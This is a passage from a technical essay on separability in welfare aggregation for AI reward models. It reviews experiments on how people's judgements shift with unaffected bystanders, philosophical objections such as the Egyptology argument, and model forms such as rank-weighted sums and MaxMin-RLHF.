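Many of the features in the final model have a similar problem, because they compare the two sides. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier paper on the same data, added one for dilemmas in which the sides differ only in age, because the simpler model predicted that 42 per cent of participants would save a man over a boy in one dilemma, when only 11 per cent did. With the new feature, the value of saving the man depends on whether the alternative is to save a boy. We could treat this as an interaction within the complete outcome, in which one of them lives and the other dies. But no bystander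 is involved, so the improved fit is not evidence of a background effect.

### The same lives saved amid greater need

Older research varies the background more directly. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk.

In one study, 162 students considered whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to a camp of Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp, whether it held 11,000 refugees or 250,000. The students judged the plane worth sending 93 per cent of the time for the small camps, but only 59 per cent for the large ones. These figures leave out the 17 per cent of students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp. The probability of approval was much lower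 for the large camps but still above one half, so the majority judgement did not reverse.

A smaller study with 54 students came closer to a reversal. The students compared programmes to improve roads or reduce unemployment with a programme to save 4,500 refugees, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 when the refugees were in the small camp and −0.20 when they were in the large one. The difference is statistically significant, but Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did not test whether −0.20 is significantly below zero, which a reversal would require.

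A simple model shows how the same attitude can change only the choice probabilities in one kind of choice but reverse the preference in another. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a finding that people's sense of a war's scale grows with roughly the 0.32 power of the number of deaths. Suppose the reward for an outcome is minus that power of the death toll. Reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then adds about 2.3 to the reward, while reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000 adds about 0.13. Fewer deaths are always better, so in choices about the number of deaths alone, the background death toll can change the choice probabilities but not which option is preferred. But if a road programme adds 1 to the reward, saving the thousand lives is better than the roads in the first case and worse in the second, a reversal that a test trading only lives against lives would miss.

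Participants might have marked down the large camps for reasons other than their size, such as a belief that scarce water would cause riots there or that disease would spread faster. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that these worries should have been strongest in large camps that had received little aid, but students marked down the large camps by about as much when most people there already had clean water. In the smaller study, only one participant mentioned riots, and seven mentioned contagion, some as a reason to help the larger camp.

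The effect depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Of these, 65 per cent gave higher numbers for diseases that killed more people. The median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 for diseases killing 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. The same students then ranked three treatments side by side, after being told how many lives each would save. Sixty per cent ranked them by lives saved, and only 16 per cent by the proportion of deaths prevented.

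A tester who shows participants only one background at a time may therefore find an effect that mostly disappears when they can compare backgrounds. The basic finding extends beyond these students, since *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites other studies in which people were less willing to help the same number of victims when more people were in need.

### Population size and average welfare

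*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people judge populations, several of which are relevant to separability when the number of people varies. In one, 369 participants rated how adding a person would change a world that was either empty or contained 10 billion people with neutral lives, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). On average, they judged that adding a happy person made either world better and adding an unhappy person made either world worse, but both judgements were weaker for the populated world. The average rating for adding a happy person was 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. For an unhappy person, the ratings were 2.38 and 3.14.

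Another experiment did find a change of direction. Participants rated which of two civilisations should exist, one ten times as large as the other, with everyone in both equally happy. A rating above 4 favoured the larger.

| Sizes compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 |

A sum that gives every happy person the same term t can't match these averages. The larger civilisation always has the higher total if t is positive, and the smaller one always does if t is negative, so the preference could not switch as the numbers grow. Average welfare can't explain the switch either, because it is the same in both civilisations, and participants who judged by it should be indifferent.

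Overcrowding might explain the change of direction. The researchers told participants that resources and space would be no problem and excluded people who did not accept this, but several participants still mentioned crowding. Ratings also fell with the size of the civilisation when everyone's life was neutral, from 4.65 to 3.48. If participants assumed that people in a huge civilisation would be less happy, we can't infer anything about separability from the change.

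When Caviola and colleagues held total welfare constant, participants preferred a higher average. They favoured 4,000 people at 60 over 6,000 at 40, and 6,000 people at −40 over 4,000 at −60. A critical-level sum can produce both preferences, even though they look like averaging. With g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/50) and a critical level of 20, the preferred population scores higher in each pair, at about 1,476 against 1,326 for the happy populations and −9,331 against −10,599 for the unhappy ones.

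A further experiment provides better evidence of averaging. Participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world as long as this raised the average. In the earlier experiment, participants judged that adding an unhappy person to a neutral world made it worse. Together these results suggest a background reversal, but they come from separate experiments. A direct test would ask the same participants about adding a person at the same level to both worlds.

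These experiments also show that numerical welfare scales are hard to use. In one, 159 of the 622 people recruited failed a question about what level 0 meant, and most of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Participants' answers also depended on their instructions. When they compared 1,000 people at 100 with 100,000 people at 70, those told to follow their gut reaction leaned towards the smaller population, with an average rating of 3.51. Those told to think carefully leaned slightly towards the larger one, at 4.21. Caviola and colleagues had expected careful thought to make people favour total welfare, since working out a total takes more effort than comparing averages.

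People's judgements may also depend on the options they are given. Reinstein reports in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* that Stijn Bruers, one of two independent evaluators, had weak confidence in the finding that people judge adding a happy person to be as good as adding an unhappy person is bad. Bruers expects such judgements to depend on which other populations could be chosen. A tester should therefore offer the same number of options in every version and change only the background.

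### Fair chances and fair results

People can also reverse a choice about fairness when no bystander is involved. Suppose Ann already has four tickets in a lottery for a single prize, Bob has none, and a judge has ten more to divide between them. Giving Ann three and Bob seven makes their chances equal. Now suppose the organisers have drawn the winning ticket and announce that it is one of the judge's ten. Ann's original four no longer matter, so giving each of them five makes their chances equal.

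Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues tested choices of this kind in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020). The most common pattern was to choose what was fair before the uncertainty was resolved, then switch to what was fair afterwards.

Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. People might care only about consequences but change their minds as events unfold, in which case they might want to commit themselves in advance. Or they might apply a rule of fairness to whatever situation they are in, and plan from the start to do so. To tell these apart, the researchers asked participants to plan for different contingencies and looked at whether participants wanted to commit themselves. The researchers concluded that people differ, but that the most common attitude is a consistent preference for applying simple rules.

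In the lottery example, the judge's information about the draw changes but no unaffected person's welfare does, so the switch is not a background reversal. As with Diamond's coin flip, a sum over people could represent both choices if its terms depended on current chances of winning.

Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, report that most of their participants tried to make chances fair and also changed how much risk they took because they were concerned about unequal results. If a separability test describes benefits as chances, changing a bystander's result could therefore change people's answers by making unequal results more or less likely. It is simpler to start with guaranteed outcomes and add lotteries only after measuring how bystanders' results affect judgements about those outcomes.

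## Deciding whether a violation is an error or a value

A developer who finds a reversal in people's judgements has to decide whether the reward should reproduce it. Fitting a reward that sums over people removes the reversal, so choosing that form is an ethical decision, even if nobody intends it as one.

Some reversals are plain contradictions. Suppose two patients each have up to 20 years of good health to lose, and a judge reads how many years each would keep under two treatment plans. She prefers (8, 8) to (4, 15). Later she reads how many years each would lose under the same plans, and prefers (16, 5) to (12, 12). She has now ranked the same two outcomes in opposite orders, so no single ordering can fit both preferences.

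A judge who reverses when the background changes has ranked four different outcomes. Someone who follows the rank-weighted sum puts them in this order, from best to worst:

(4, 15, 20), (8, 8, 20), (8, 8, 0), (4, 15, 0).

Her rule ranks every list of welfare levels, and its rankings never run in a circle, so her ordering is complete and transitive. A complete and transitive ordering can still violate separability, as hers does, so anyone who wants to correct her has to argue for separability itself.

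### The case for correcting background reversals

The best-known argument is the Egyptology objection to average welfare. According to Tarsney and colleagues, it goes back to the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1981, and Derek Parfit introduced the ancient Egyptians in 1984. Suppose a couple expect their child to have a welfare of 5, and the average for everyone else who ever lives is 4.9. Having the child would raise the average. But if archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians lived better than anyone thought, so that the average for everyone else is really 5.1, having the child would lower it, although the Egyptians' lives seem to have nothing to do with the couple's decision.

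The objection also applies when the population is fixed. When the third person in the running example is an ancient Egyptian, the rank-weighted sum favours (8, 8) if the Egyptian's welfare was 0 and (4, 15) if it was 20. A hospital using this rule would need to know the Egyptian's welfare before choosing how to treat its patients, even though the treatment can't affect the Egyptian.

One response is to compare people only with their contemporaries. The philosopher Kalle Grill defends the sum of generational averages, described earlier, for this reason. Tarsney and colleagues reply that many contemporaries are just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians, whom she could not have known about. If insects count, parents who expect a happy child might have reason to avoid having the child in a year when periodical cicadas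 hatch, because the child would raise the average more in a smaller generation.

Another response is to average only over people in the future. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can set people with the same values against each other. In their example, Ann can add either a life at 0 that will end before Ben chooses, or a life at −1 that will still lie in Ben's future. Ben then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

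- If Ann adds the life at 0, Ben can ignore it, so he adds the one person at 6. The average from Ann's point of view is 3.
- If Ann adds the life at −1, Ben has to include it. Adding three people at 5 gives him an average of 3.5, against 2.5 for one person at 6, so he adds the three. The average from Ann's point of view is also 3.5.

Ann therefore adds the life at −1. Both would have preferred a life at 0 followed by three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

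These examples count against particular violations, but there is also a positive case for separability. Ng finds the principle compelling, and Thomas, in a survey of separability in population ethics, considers it plausible "at least as a principle of beneficence". If the aim is to do people good, someone who neither gains nor loses gives us no reason to prefer either option. Thomas's qualification matters because a judge might also care about fairness or equality.

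*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives such concerns less weight. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully.) It applies Harsanyi's theorem to an AI that combines everyone's preferences. It argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their individual utilities already reflect. An AI with an extra term for equality could choose something that everyone thinks is worse. The post concludes that the intuition behind the extra term is "untrustworthy" and should give way to the theorem's axioms.

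This conclusion is too strong. The theorem shows that the axioms and the intuition cannot all be right, but not which of them is wrong. One commenter said that anyone who dislikes the theorem's conclusion should be asked which premise they reject. Another described two agents fighting for control of the universe, one to turn it into paperclips and the other to turn it into staples. Each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off has to prefer an even lottery between the two results to either result for certain, which violates expected utility theory. As in Diamond's case, someone who cares about fairness has a reason to question a premise about risk.

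The argument also depends on gambles. When outcomes are certain, the rank-weighted sum never gives a higher score to an outcome that is worse for everyone, so a judge can have background reversals and still respect unanimous preferences.

A more practical worry is manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in our galaxy maximise average welfare, people in Andromeda maximise total welfare, and the two groups can interact only by exchanging messages. The Andromedans could create a vast number of small animals with welfare near 0 and send us proof. The average welfare of everyone our choices don't affect would then be close to 0, so we would have to choose almost as if we were maximising total welfare.

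The same thing can happen on a small scale. Beside one person at 10, averaging favours adding one person at 6 over adding two at 5. If someone first adds three people at 0, averaging favours adding the two at 5 instead, by 3.33 to 3.2. Tarsney and Thomas don't give this objection much weight, because nearly every agent is open to some kind of exploitation. The problem is more serious for an automated system that allocates scarce goods, since anyone who controls its information about unaffected people could steer its decisions.

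### The case for respecting them

Egalitarians can reply that equality is a relation between people, so other people's welfare must matter. Raising someone's welfare from 4 to 8 narrows the gap with a person at 20 and widens the gap with a person at 0.

Replacing her view with extra priority for the worse off would restore separability and keep some of her concern for equality, but it would change some of her judgments. In a reply to Fleurbaey, Broome describes two alternatives that prioritarians must rank as equally good, although egalitarians must think one is better.

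In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that we should care about inequality because gains and losses should be weighed differently when they fall on different people than when they fall on one. Someone who gives up a certain 8 for an even chance of 4 or 15 takes the risk for her own possible benefit, but when one person gets 4 so that another can have 15, the first person gets nothing in return. In their view, a concern with unequal outcomes can explain this difference only if it also covers unfair inequality in people's expected utilities. If they are right, we have reason to doubt Harsanyi's premises, because those premises link avoiding inequality to avoiding risk.

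The case for respecting judgements about group balance is even simpler. A judge who wants one northerner and one southerner on a committee cares about the first member's home town because the two members will make decisions together. She has no reason to care about a committee that sat in ancient Egypt, so the Egyptology objection doesn't apply to her view.

The case is weaker for average welfare. Grill thinks that adding one more future person at some unexceptional positive level of welfare has no value, but that how well future generations live does matter. Tarsney and colleagues agree that many people have such intuitions but doubt that averaging captures them. Averaging treats an extra life as neutral only if its welfare exactly equals the average. A view with a range of critical levels, on which adding any slightly good life makes things neither better nor worse, fits the intuition better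 and is separable. A judge who gives Grill's reason might therefore accept this separable view once she sees it.

Tarsney and colleagues also don't claim that anyone troubled by the Egyptology objection must accept full separability. On a relational egalitarian view, it might be wrong to create someone with a slightly good life if that person would be much worse off than others in the same community. People may disagree with this view, but it isn't absurd in the way consulting Egyptologists is. In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cat, Cat's level can change how we should treat Ann and Ben because Ben works with her. Someone who works with neither Ann nor Ben adds the same amount to both scores, even if that person works with Cat, so facts about ancient Egypt cannot change the verdict.

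The Egyptology objection is therefore strong evidence against counting just anyone's welfare as background, but much weaker evidence against counting the welfare of people on the same ward.

### Unfairness as a harm to particular people

Broome proposes dispersing the badness of inequality by counting unfairness as a harm to the welfare of the people who suffer it. This might let us respect such judgements while keeping separability.

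The rank-weighted sum shows how this could work. Suppose each person loses a quarter of the gap between them and every person who is better off. Someone at 4 beside people at 15 and 20 loses a quarter of 11 and a quarter of 16, which leaves them at −2.75. Here are the adjusted levels for the running example:

| Original levels | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 0) | 8 | 8 | −4 | 12 |
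| (4, 15, 0) | 1.25 | 15 | −4.75 | 11.5 |
| (8, 8, 20) | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| (4, 15, 20) | −2.75 | 13.75 | 20 | 31 |

For every outcome with three people, the total is half the rank-weighted score. The judge's verdicts haven't changed, but they no longer violate separability. In the first two rows, the third person is affected, because (4, 15) makes that person's disadvantage worse. In the last two rows, the third person is unaffected, but the other two face a choice between (5, 5) and (−2.75, 13.75), which differs from their choice in the first two rows.

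Adjusting welfare levels is risky because it can reconcile any judgement with separability. Given any score for three-person outcomes, we can call a third of it each person's adjusted welfare. The adjusted levels then add up to the score, so separability no longer rules out any ordering that has a score. Broome therefore insists on justifying the adjustment case by case.

Broome's own theory of fairness supplies part of the justification. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, the theory is about people's claims to some good, and its basic principle is to treat equal claims equally. Whether one person has been treated fairly therefore depends on how others have been treated. If two patients have equal claims to a drug, the fairness of their treatment depends only on how the hospital divides the drug. An ancient Egyptian had no claim to it, so the Egyptian's welfare cannot make the division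 unfair.

The size of the harm also needs checking. In the table, a person with 4 years of good health beside people with 15 and 20 is at −2.75, which is lower than the 0 they would have if nobody had any healthy years. It is hard to believe that unfairness is so bad for someone that they would be better off with no healthy years. A smaller harm doesn't solve the problem, because the reversal occurs only if each person loses more than 21 per cent of each gap, and that already puts the person with 4 years below −1.7. A judge who stands by the reversal but rejects this implication must object to inequality for some reason besides the harm to individuals. Dispersing the harm would then capture only part of her view.

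Counting unfairness as a harm to the person treated unfairly preserves separability only when people have claims to the same good and the harm is believable. Even then, it doesn't save a reward that scores each person using only their own health and age, because each person's term must also include information about how others were treated.

### When the background is very large

Tarsney and Thomas give a different reason why violations of separability may matter less in practice. They prove that when the background population is large enough, many non-additive rules give the same verdicts as an additive one.

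For average welfare, the additive counterpart is a critical-level sum. Suppose N people exist already, with average welfare c, and we add m people with total welfare T. The average changes by

(T − cm) / (m + N).

The numerator is the critical-level sum for the new people, with the background average as the critical level. The denominator differs between two additions only if they add different numbers of people, and that difference hardly matters when N is very large.

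The closer the choice is, the larger N has to be. If the background average is 3.9, the critical-level sums are 2.1 for adding one person at 6 and 2.2 for adding two at 5. Average welfare also ranks adding two higher once there are more than 20 people in the background. If the background average is 3.99, there must be more than 200.

Many egalitarian rules come to agree with prioritarian ones. One of the rules that Tarsney and Thomas study subtracts a penalty from total welfare, equal to a constant α times the number of people times the average gap between them. With α = 3/8, it ranks three-person outcomes exactly as the rank-weighted sum does. Against a very large background in which everyone is at 10, the contribution of a person at w approaches

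w − 0.75 × (distance between w and 10).

The pair (8, 8) then contributes 13 and (4, 15) contributes 10.75, so (8, 8) is better. One more bystander at 0 or 20 can't change that. But if everyone in the large background were at 0, or everyone at 20, (4, 15) would be better.

Asheim and Zuber's rule, with its rank weights βʳ, is an exception. As the background grows, its rankings converge to those of a version of leximin, which is separable but gives absolute priority to the worse off. With β = ½ and a background of only ten people at 100, the rule already ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

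Real backgrounds may well be large enough for these results to apply. Tarsney and Thomas assume that there have been at least a hundred billion wild mammals at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them die each year. That makes more than 6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. Even if each animal counts in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background is equivalent to about 10¹³ people.

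They illustrate the effect by asking how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. They assume that ten billion people are alive with a welfare of 1, that the catastrophe has a probability of one half, that 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will live later if it is avoided, and that the background average is 0. The table shows how much welfare each living person should give up for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk, if the aim is to maximise expected average welfare.

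| Background population | Welfare worth giving up per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

The critical-level sum also gives 0.02. Adding a background population of 10¹³ people brings average welfare much closer to this figure, but it is still far off because the background population is small compared with the future population at stake.

Tarsney and Thomas conclude that additivity can be a useful rule of thumb even for people who reject it as a principle. But a developer can't use just any sum, because which additive rule is the right approximation depends on the background population. The approximation is therefore also open to the Egyptology objection. If archaeologists revise their estimate of average welfare from 4.9 to 5.1, the critical level rises with it, and adding a child at 5 changes from good to bad.

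The result also removes one reason to favor averaging, which was supposed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the background population is large and has an average welfare of 0, averaging leads to something close to that conclusion, because adding enough lives barely worth living is better under averaging than adding any given number of excellent lives.

More importantly for reward models, many judgements involve a small background. When a judge cares about fairness among three patients and a choice affects only two of them, the background is the third patient. When a judge wants a balanced committee of two, the background for choosing one member is the other member. The existence of 10¹⁷ dead mammals gives a developer no reason to ignore the third patient, unless the judge thinks the mammals count in the same comparison.

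### Four checks

A developer can go through the following questions in order when a judgement reverses.

1. *Did the outcome change, or only its wording?* Write out what happens to each person in both cases. If the lists match, the judge has contradicted herself. If she assumed something that isn't in the description, such as that a larger camp is more dangerous, add it to the lists before comparing them.
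2. *Does the judgement survive seeing both cases side by side?* Some background effects largely disappear when people can compare, as they did when students ranked medical treatments together. The judge should be free to keep both verdicts, because someone who feels pressure to look consistent may give up a reversal she could have defended.
3. *Can she give a reason that mentions the background?* The reason should explain how the unaffected person bears on the choice between the others. It can then be tested by keeping that person's welfare the same and changing the relationship, for example by moving the person to another century.
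4. *Who has the authority to overrule her?* If the judgement passes the first three checks, rejecting it means taking a side in a moral disagreement.

The third check may also reveal that she was answering a different question. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes judging how good an option is from judging whether it is permissible. A judge might think that (4, 15) is better but that choosing it would break a promise to the first patient. Separability concerns only which outcome is better, so the promise needs separate treatment.

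Baum and Slavkovik's main argument bears on the fourth check. They argue that combining many people's judgements, which developers sometimes do in the hope of avoiding ethical disputes, still requires moral decisions about who gets a say, how to collect their judgements and how to combine them. Choosing a model is also a moral decision, because a developer who fits a sum to judgements that contain reversals overrules some of the judges without telling them.

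A judge can correct her own mistakes, so the first two checks rarely raise a question of authority. If a reversal remains after both checks and she has a reason for it, a developer's preference for separability isn't enough to justify discarding it. The decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the allocation, such as a hospital's ethics committee, preferably after hearing from the patients. Annotators don't have the final word either, because being hired to compare outcomes doesn't give them the right to set hospital policy.

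### The checks applied

The judge who changed her mind when the plans were described in years lost instead of years kept fails the first check. Subtracting each number from 20 shows that both descriptions are of the same plans. The developer can show her both descriptions together and use the answer she settles on. If she can't settle on one, her answers don't support a confident preference either way.

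Suppose a judge would rather save 4,500 refugees than improve roads when the refugees are in a small camp, but prefers the roads when the camp is large. The outcomes differ, because more people remain in danger in the large camp. When she sees the cases together, she says that the rescue had seemed too small to matter in the large camp, but that 4,500 lives are worth as much in either one, and she chooses the refugees both times. Her reversal fails the second check, and correcting it respects her considered view. If she had kept both verdicts, the developer would have needed to hear her reason before deciding whether the reversal was an error or a value.

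The last case is a ward where three patients have equal claims to a drug. A judge prefers giving the first two patients (8, 8) healthy years rather than (4, 15) when the third gets none, and the reverse when the third gets 20. The two choices involve different outcomes, and she keeps both verdicts when she sees them together. She says that when one patient gets nothing, nobody else should get far ahead, but when one already has 20 years, giving another 15 leaves fewer people far behind. If the third person is instead an ancient Egyptian, she says that whether that person had 0 or 20 years makes no difference.

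Her reversal passes the first three checks, and the Egyptology objection gives no reason to dismiss it. The ethics committee might still overrule her, perhaps because it doesn't want one patient's treatment to depend on another's medical records. The developer can then fit a separable reward, but should record that the committee chose separability and the judge disagreed.

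## Choosing a model that can represent the judgements

When the people responsible for an allocation decide to respect a background reversal, the developer needs a reward that isn't a sum over people. Adding one term to the sum is often enough.

### What happens if the sum stays

The judge who follows the rank-weighted sum chooses (8, 8) over (4, 15) 73 per cent of the time when the third person is at 0, but 12 per cent of the time when the third person is at 20. A sum over people must predict the same rate for both levels, so at best it predicts her average rate in the training data. That average is 43 per cent if the two levels are equally common and 61 per cent if the third person is at 0 in four cases out of five.

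Suppose a developer trains the additive model on data in which the third person is at 0 in four cases out of five, then deploys it in a hospital where the third person is at 20 in four cases out of five.

| | Judge chooses (8, 8) | Sum predicts | Log loss of the sum | Log loss of a model that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 61% | 61% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| New hospital | 24% | 61% | 0.83 | 0.41 |

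In the new hospital, the sum does worse than a model that always predicts 50 per cent, which has a log loss of 0.69. The sum recommends (8, 8) every time, which matches the judge's usual choice in 80 per cent of the training cases but only 20 per cent of the new ones. Checking the sum against the overall rate in the training data would not reveal the problem, because it predicts that rate exactly. Retraining it in the new hospital would only change its single prediction to 24 per cent.

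*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that depends on the condition that fails here. If users' utilities are linear in the model's features, a model fitted to pooled answers affects everyone's average welfare exactly as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. The theorem also requires the questions to have the same distribution in training and in use.

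### Adding a feature of the whole group

The smallest change keeps the sum and adds a number that describes the group:

V(w) = v(w₁) + … + v(wₙ) + λf(w),

where λ is a weight and f might be the lowest welfare level, the average, the number of people or a measure of inequality.

One such term is enough to represent the judge above. For three people, the rank-weighted score equals twice the total minus the gap between the best off and the worst off. So (8, 8, 0) scores 2×16 − 8 = 24, and (4, 15, 20) scores 2×39 − 16 = 62, as before. In larger groups, subtracting a multiple of the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people gives evenly spaced rank weights.

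The feature has to shift the comparison in the same direction as the judge's reversal. The minimum doesn't work for this judge, who moves towards (4, 15) when the third person's level rises from 0 to 20. With the third person at 0, the lowest level is 0 under both options. With the third person at 20, it is 8 under (8, 8) and 4 under (4, 15), so a positive weight on the minimum helps only (8, 8). Total welfare plus the minimum would suit a judge with the opposite reversal, since it favours (4, 15) by 19 to 16 when the third person is at 0 and (8, 8) by 44 to 43 when the third person is at 20.

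With a fixed population, the number of people is constant and the average is the total on another scale, so adding either to the score cannot produce a reversal. When the population varies, a term proportional to the number of people just changes the critical level, but a curved term can reverse the ranking as the population grows. If n happy people score n − n²/10⁹, ten million people are better than one million, but ten billion are worse than one billion. The average ratings that Caviola and colleagues collected follow this pattern, although crowding might explain them.

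Estimating a single weight takes little data, and a developer can often add the feature to an existing linear reward. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a reward that is linear in its features can be non-linear in people's circumstances if the features are rich enough. A developer can estimate λ from data with only one background, but this is risky because predictions for other backgrounds then depend entirely on the formula.

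Adding an inequality term removes separability, as intended, but it can also violate the Pareto condition. Suppose the score is total welfare minus a quarter of the sum of the gaps between all pairs, which ranks three-person outcomes as the rank-weighted sum does. Raising the best-off person's welfare by 1 widens that person's gap with everyone else by 1. In a group of three, the score rises by 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. In a group of six, it falls by 0.25, even though nobody is worse off. Subtracting three quarters of the sum of gaps divided by the number of people gives the same rankings for three people and avoids the problem in larger groups.

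A developer can also count only the gaps between people with a relevant relationship, such as colleagues or patients with claims to the same drug. This excludes people without one, such as ancient Egyptians, but the data must record these relationships.

### Weights that depend on rank

The general formula for a rank-weighted sum is

V(w) = a₁w₍₁₎ + a₂w₍₂₎ + … + aₙw₍ₙ₎,

where w₍₁₎ is the lowest level and w₍ₙ₎ the highest. With positive, decreasing weights, researchers in reinforcement learning call this the generalised Gini welfare function. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its attractions: it treats people impartially, favours equality and is concave, which makes it easier to optimise.

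The function is not completely separable, but it is separable when each person keeps the same rank in all the outcomes being compared, because each person's weight is then fixed and the score is an ordinary sum. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, proves that the usual conditions for a sum are still enough on such a restricted set, apart from complications at the highest and lowest levels, where the terms can go to infinity. Each rank can then have its own curve instead of a constant weight.

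An auditor who tests only outcomes that share one rank order will therefore find that a sum fits perfectly. Wakker warns more generally that sums that fit separate regions may not combine into one sum for the whole range. In one of his examples, one term would need a slope of 1 in one region and 2 in another over the same levels.

Learning the weights takes more than one pair of options. For (8, 8) against (4, 15), the judge's choice rates give two equations:

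4a₂ − 7a₃ = 1 with the third person at 0

4a₁ − 7a₂ = −2 with the third person at 20.

That leaves three unknown weights. Comparing (8, 8) with (4, 12) while the third person is at 0 adds the equation 4a₂ − 4a₃ = 4, and the solution is a₁ = 3, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 1. A group of four needs a fourth weight, so a developer who trains a model on one group size and deploys it on another must also assume how the weights change with size.

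### A sum inside a larger formula

Some neural networks convert each person into a few numbers, add those numbers up across people and pass the totals through further layers:

V(w) = ρ(φ(w₁) + … + φ(wₙ)).

Such a reward is separable if φ produces a single number and ρ is increasing, because ρ then changes probabilities but not rankings. If φ produces two or more numbers, the reward may not be separable, even though the code adds them up across people. Broome's score, which adds the products of each pair of welfare levels, equals half the difference between the square of total welfare and the total of the squares, so each person contributes only w and w². For (8, 8, 1) the totals are 17 and 129, and (17² − 129)/2 = 80, as before. The score is not separable, because it ranks (8, 8) above (4, 15) when the bystander is at 1 and below it when the bystander is at 20.

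The form suits judgements about balance. A sum over towns cannot represent a judge who wants a committee balanced by both town and sex, but four totals can. Let the score be

√north + √south + √women + √men,

where each word stands for a number of members. Beside a northern man, a southern woman brings the score to 4 and a southern man brings it to 3.41. Beside a northern woman, the southern man is the better choice by the same margin. To learn such a formula, the developer needs comparisons in which the totals vary independently. The formula treats people anonymously if φ is the same for everyone, but it satisfies Pareto only if more welfare always raises the final score, which the developer has to build in or check.

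Some formulas of this kind represent no new rankings. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study power means, which raise each person's welfare to a power p, average the results and raise the average to the power 1/p. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to learn such a function grows only polynomially, even when the judgements are noisy. But for a fixed group with positive welfare, a power mean with any finite p ranks outcomes the same way as some sum over people. Separability fails only in the limit, when the power mean becomes the minimum or the maximum.

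### Whole outcomes with the background in the prompt

The most flexible option is a reward r(prompt, response) where the prompt describes the unaffected people, as in "The third patient will have 20 healthy years under either plan." This reward can represent any reversal, including one that nobody can yet write as a formula. Within each prompt, the Bradley-Terry chain condition is the only restriction on choices, so the reward is not guaranteed to satisfy anonymity or Pareto.

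As with users' rewards, comparisons within a prompt leave a constant in the reward undetermined. This matters if the developer later uses the reward to choose between actions that also affect the third patient.

More flexible models also need more data. Estimating one choice rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 answers, so a model that treated ten background levels as unrelated would need about 3,850 answers for a single pair of options. A language model shares information between similar prompts, so it can work with fewer, but its predictions then depend on how it generalises from the wording.

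Another option is to have one model predict how many healthy years each patient will have under each plan, then rank the predicted outcomes with an explicit score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a reason to separate prediction from preference. Under his conditions, a system that learns accurate probabilities first and applies penalties for errors afterwards is never worse than one that builds those penalties into training, whatever the user's objective. This is because training on particular penalties can merge cases that a later user would want to tell apart.

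His main result covers yes-or-no outcomes and holds only if users can apply the best decision rule without effort. Where people struggle to use probabilities, building the preferences into the prediction model can work better. For a hospital, the main advantage of keeping the score separate is that an ethics committee could change it without retraining the model.

### Objectives for users who disagree

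When the people affected are a language model's users, averaging the reward over prompts sums it across users, however flexible the reward model is. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging preferences underserves minority groups, although its evidence comes from a controlled setting with fixed assumptions about the groups.

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the average with the worst-served group. It learns a reward r_u for each group u, then looks for the language model that maximises

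min over groups u of (expected r_u − β × KL).

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls this the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious, noting that some of the work connecting such methods to social choice is still in preprint. Under this objective, as under the rule based only on the worst-off person, an unaffected group can create or break ties but can't reverse a strict preference, so the objective can't reproduce the running example.

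MaxMin-RLHF requires data on which group each person belongs to and enough answers from each group. In one experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, most users preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF approached parity only when the minority made up about 20 per cent of users. The researchers' own method uses everyone's answers to learn features that all groups share, then estimates separate weights for each group. Its win rate was up to 20 per cent higher than MaxMin-RLHF's.

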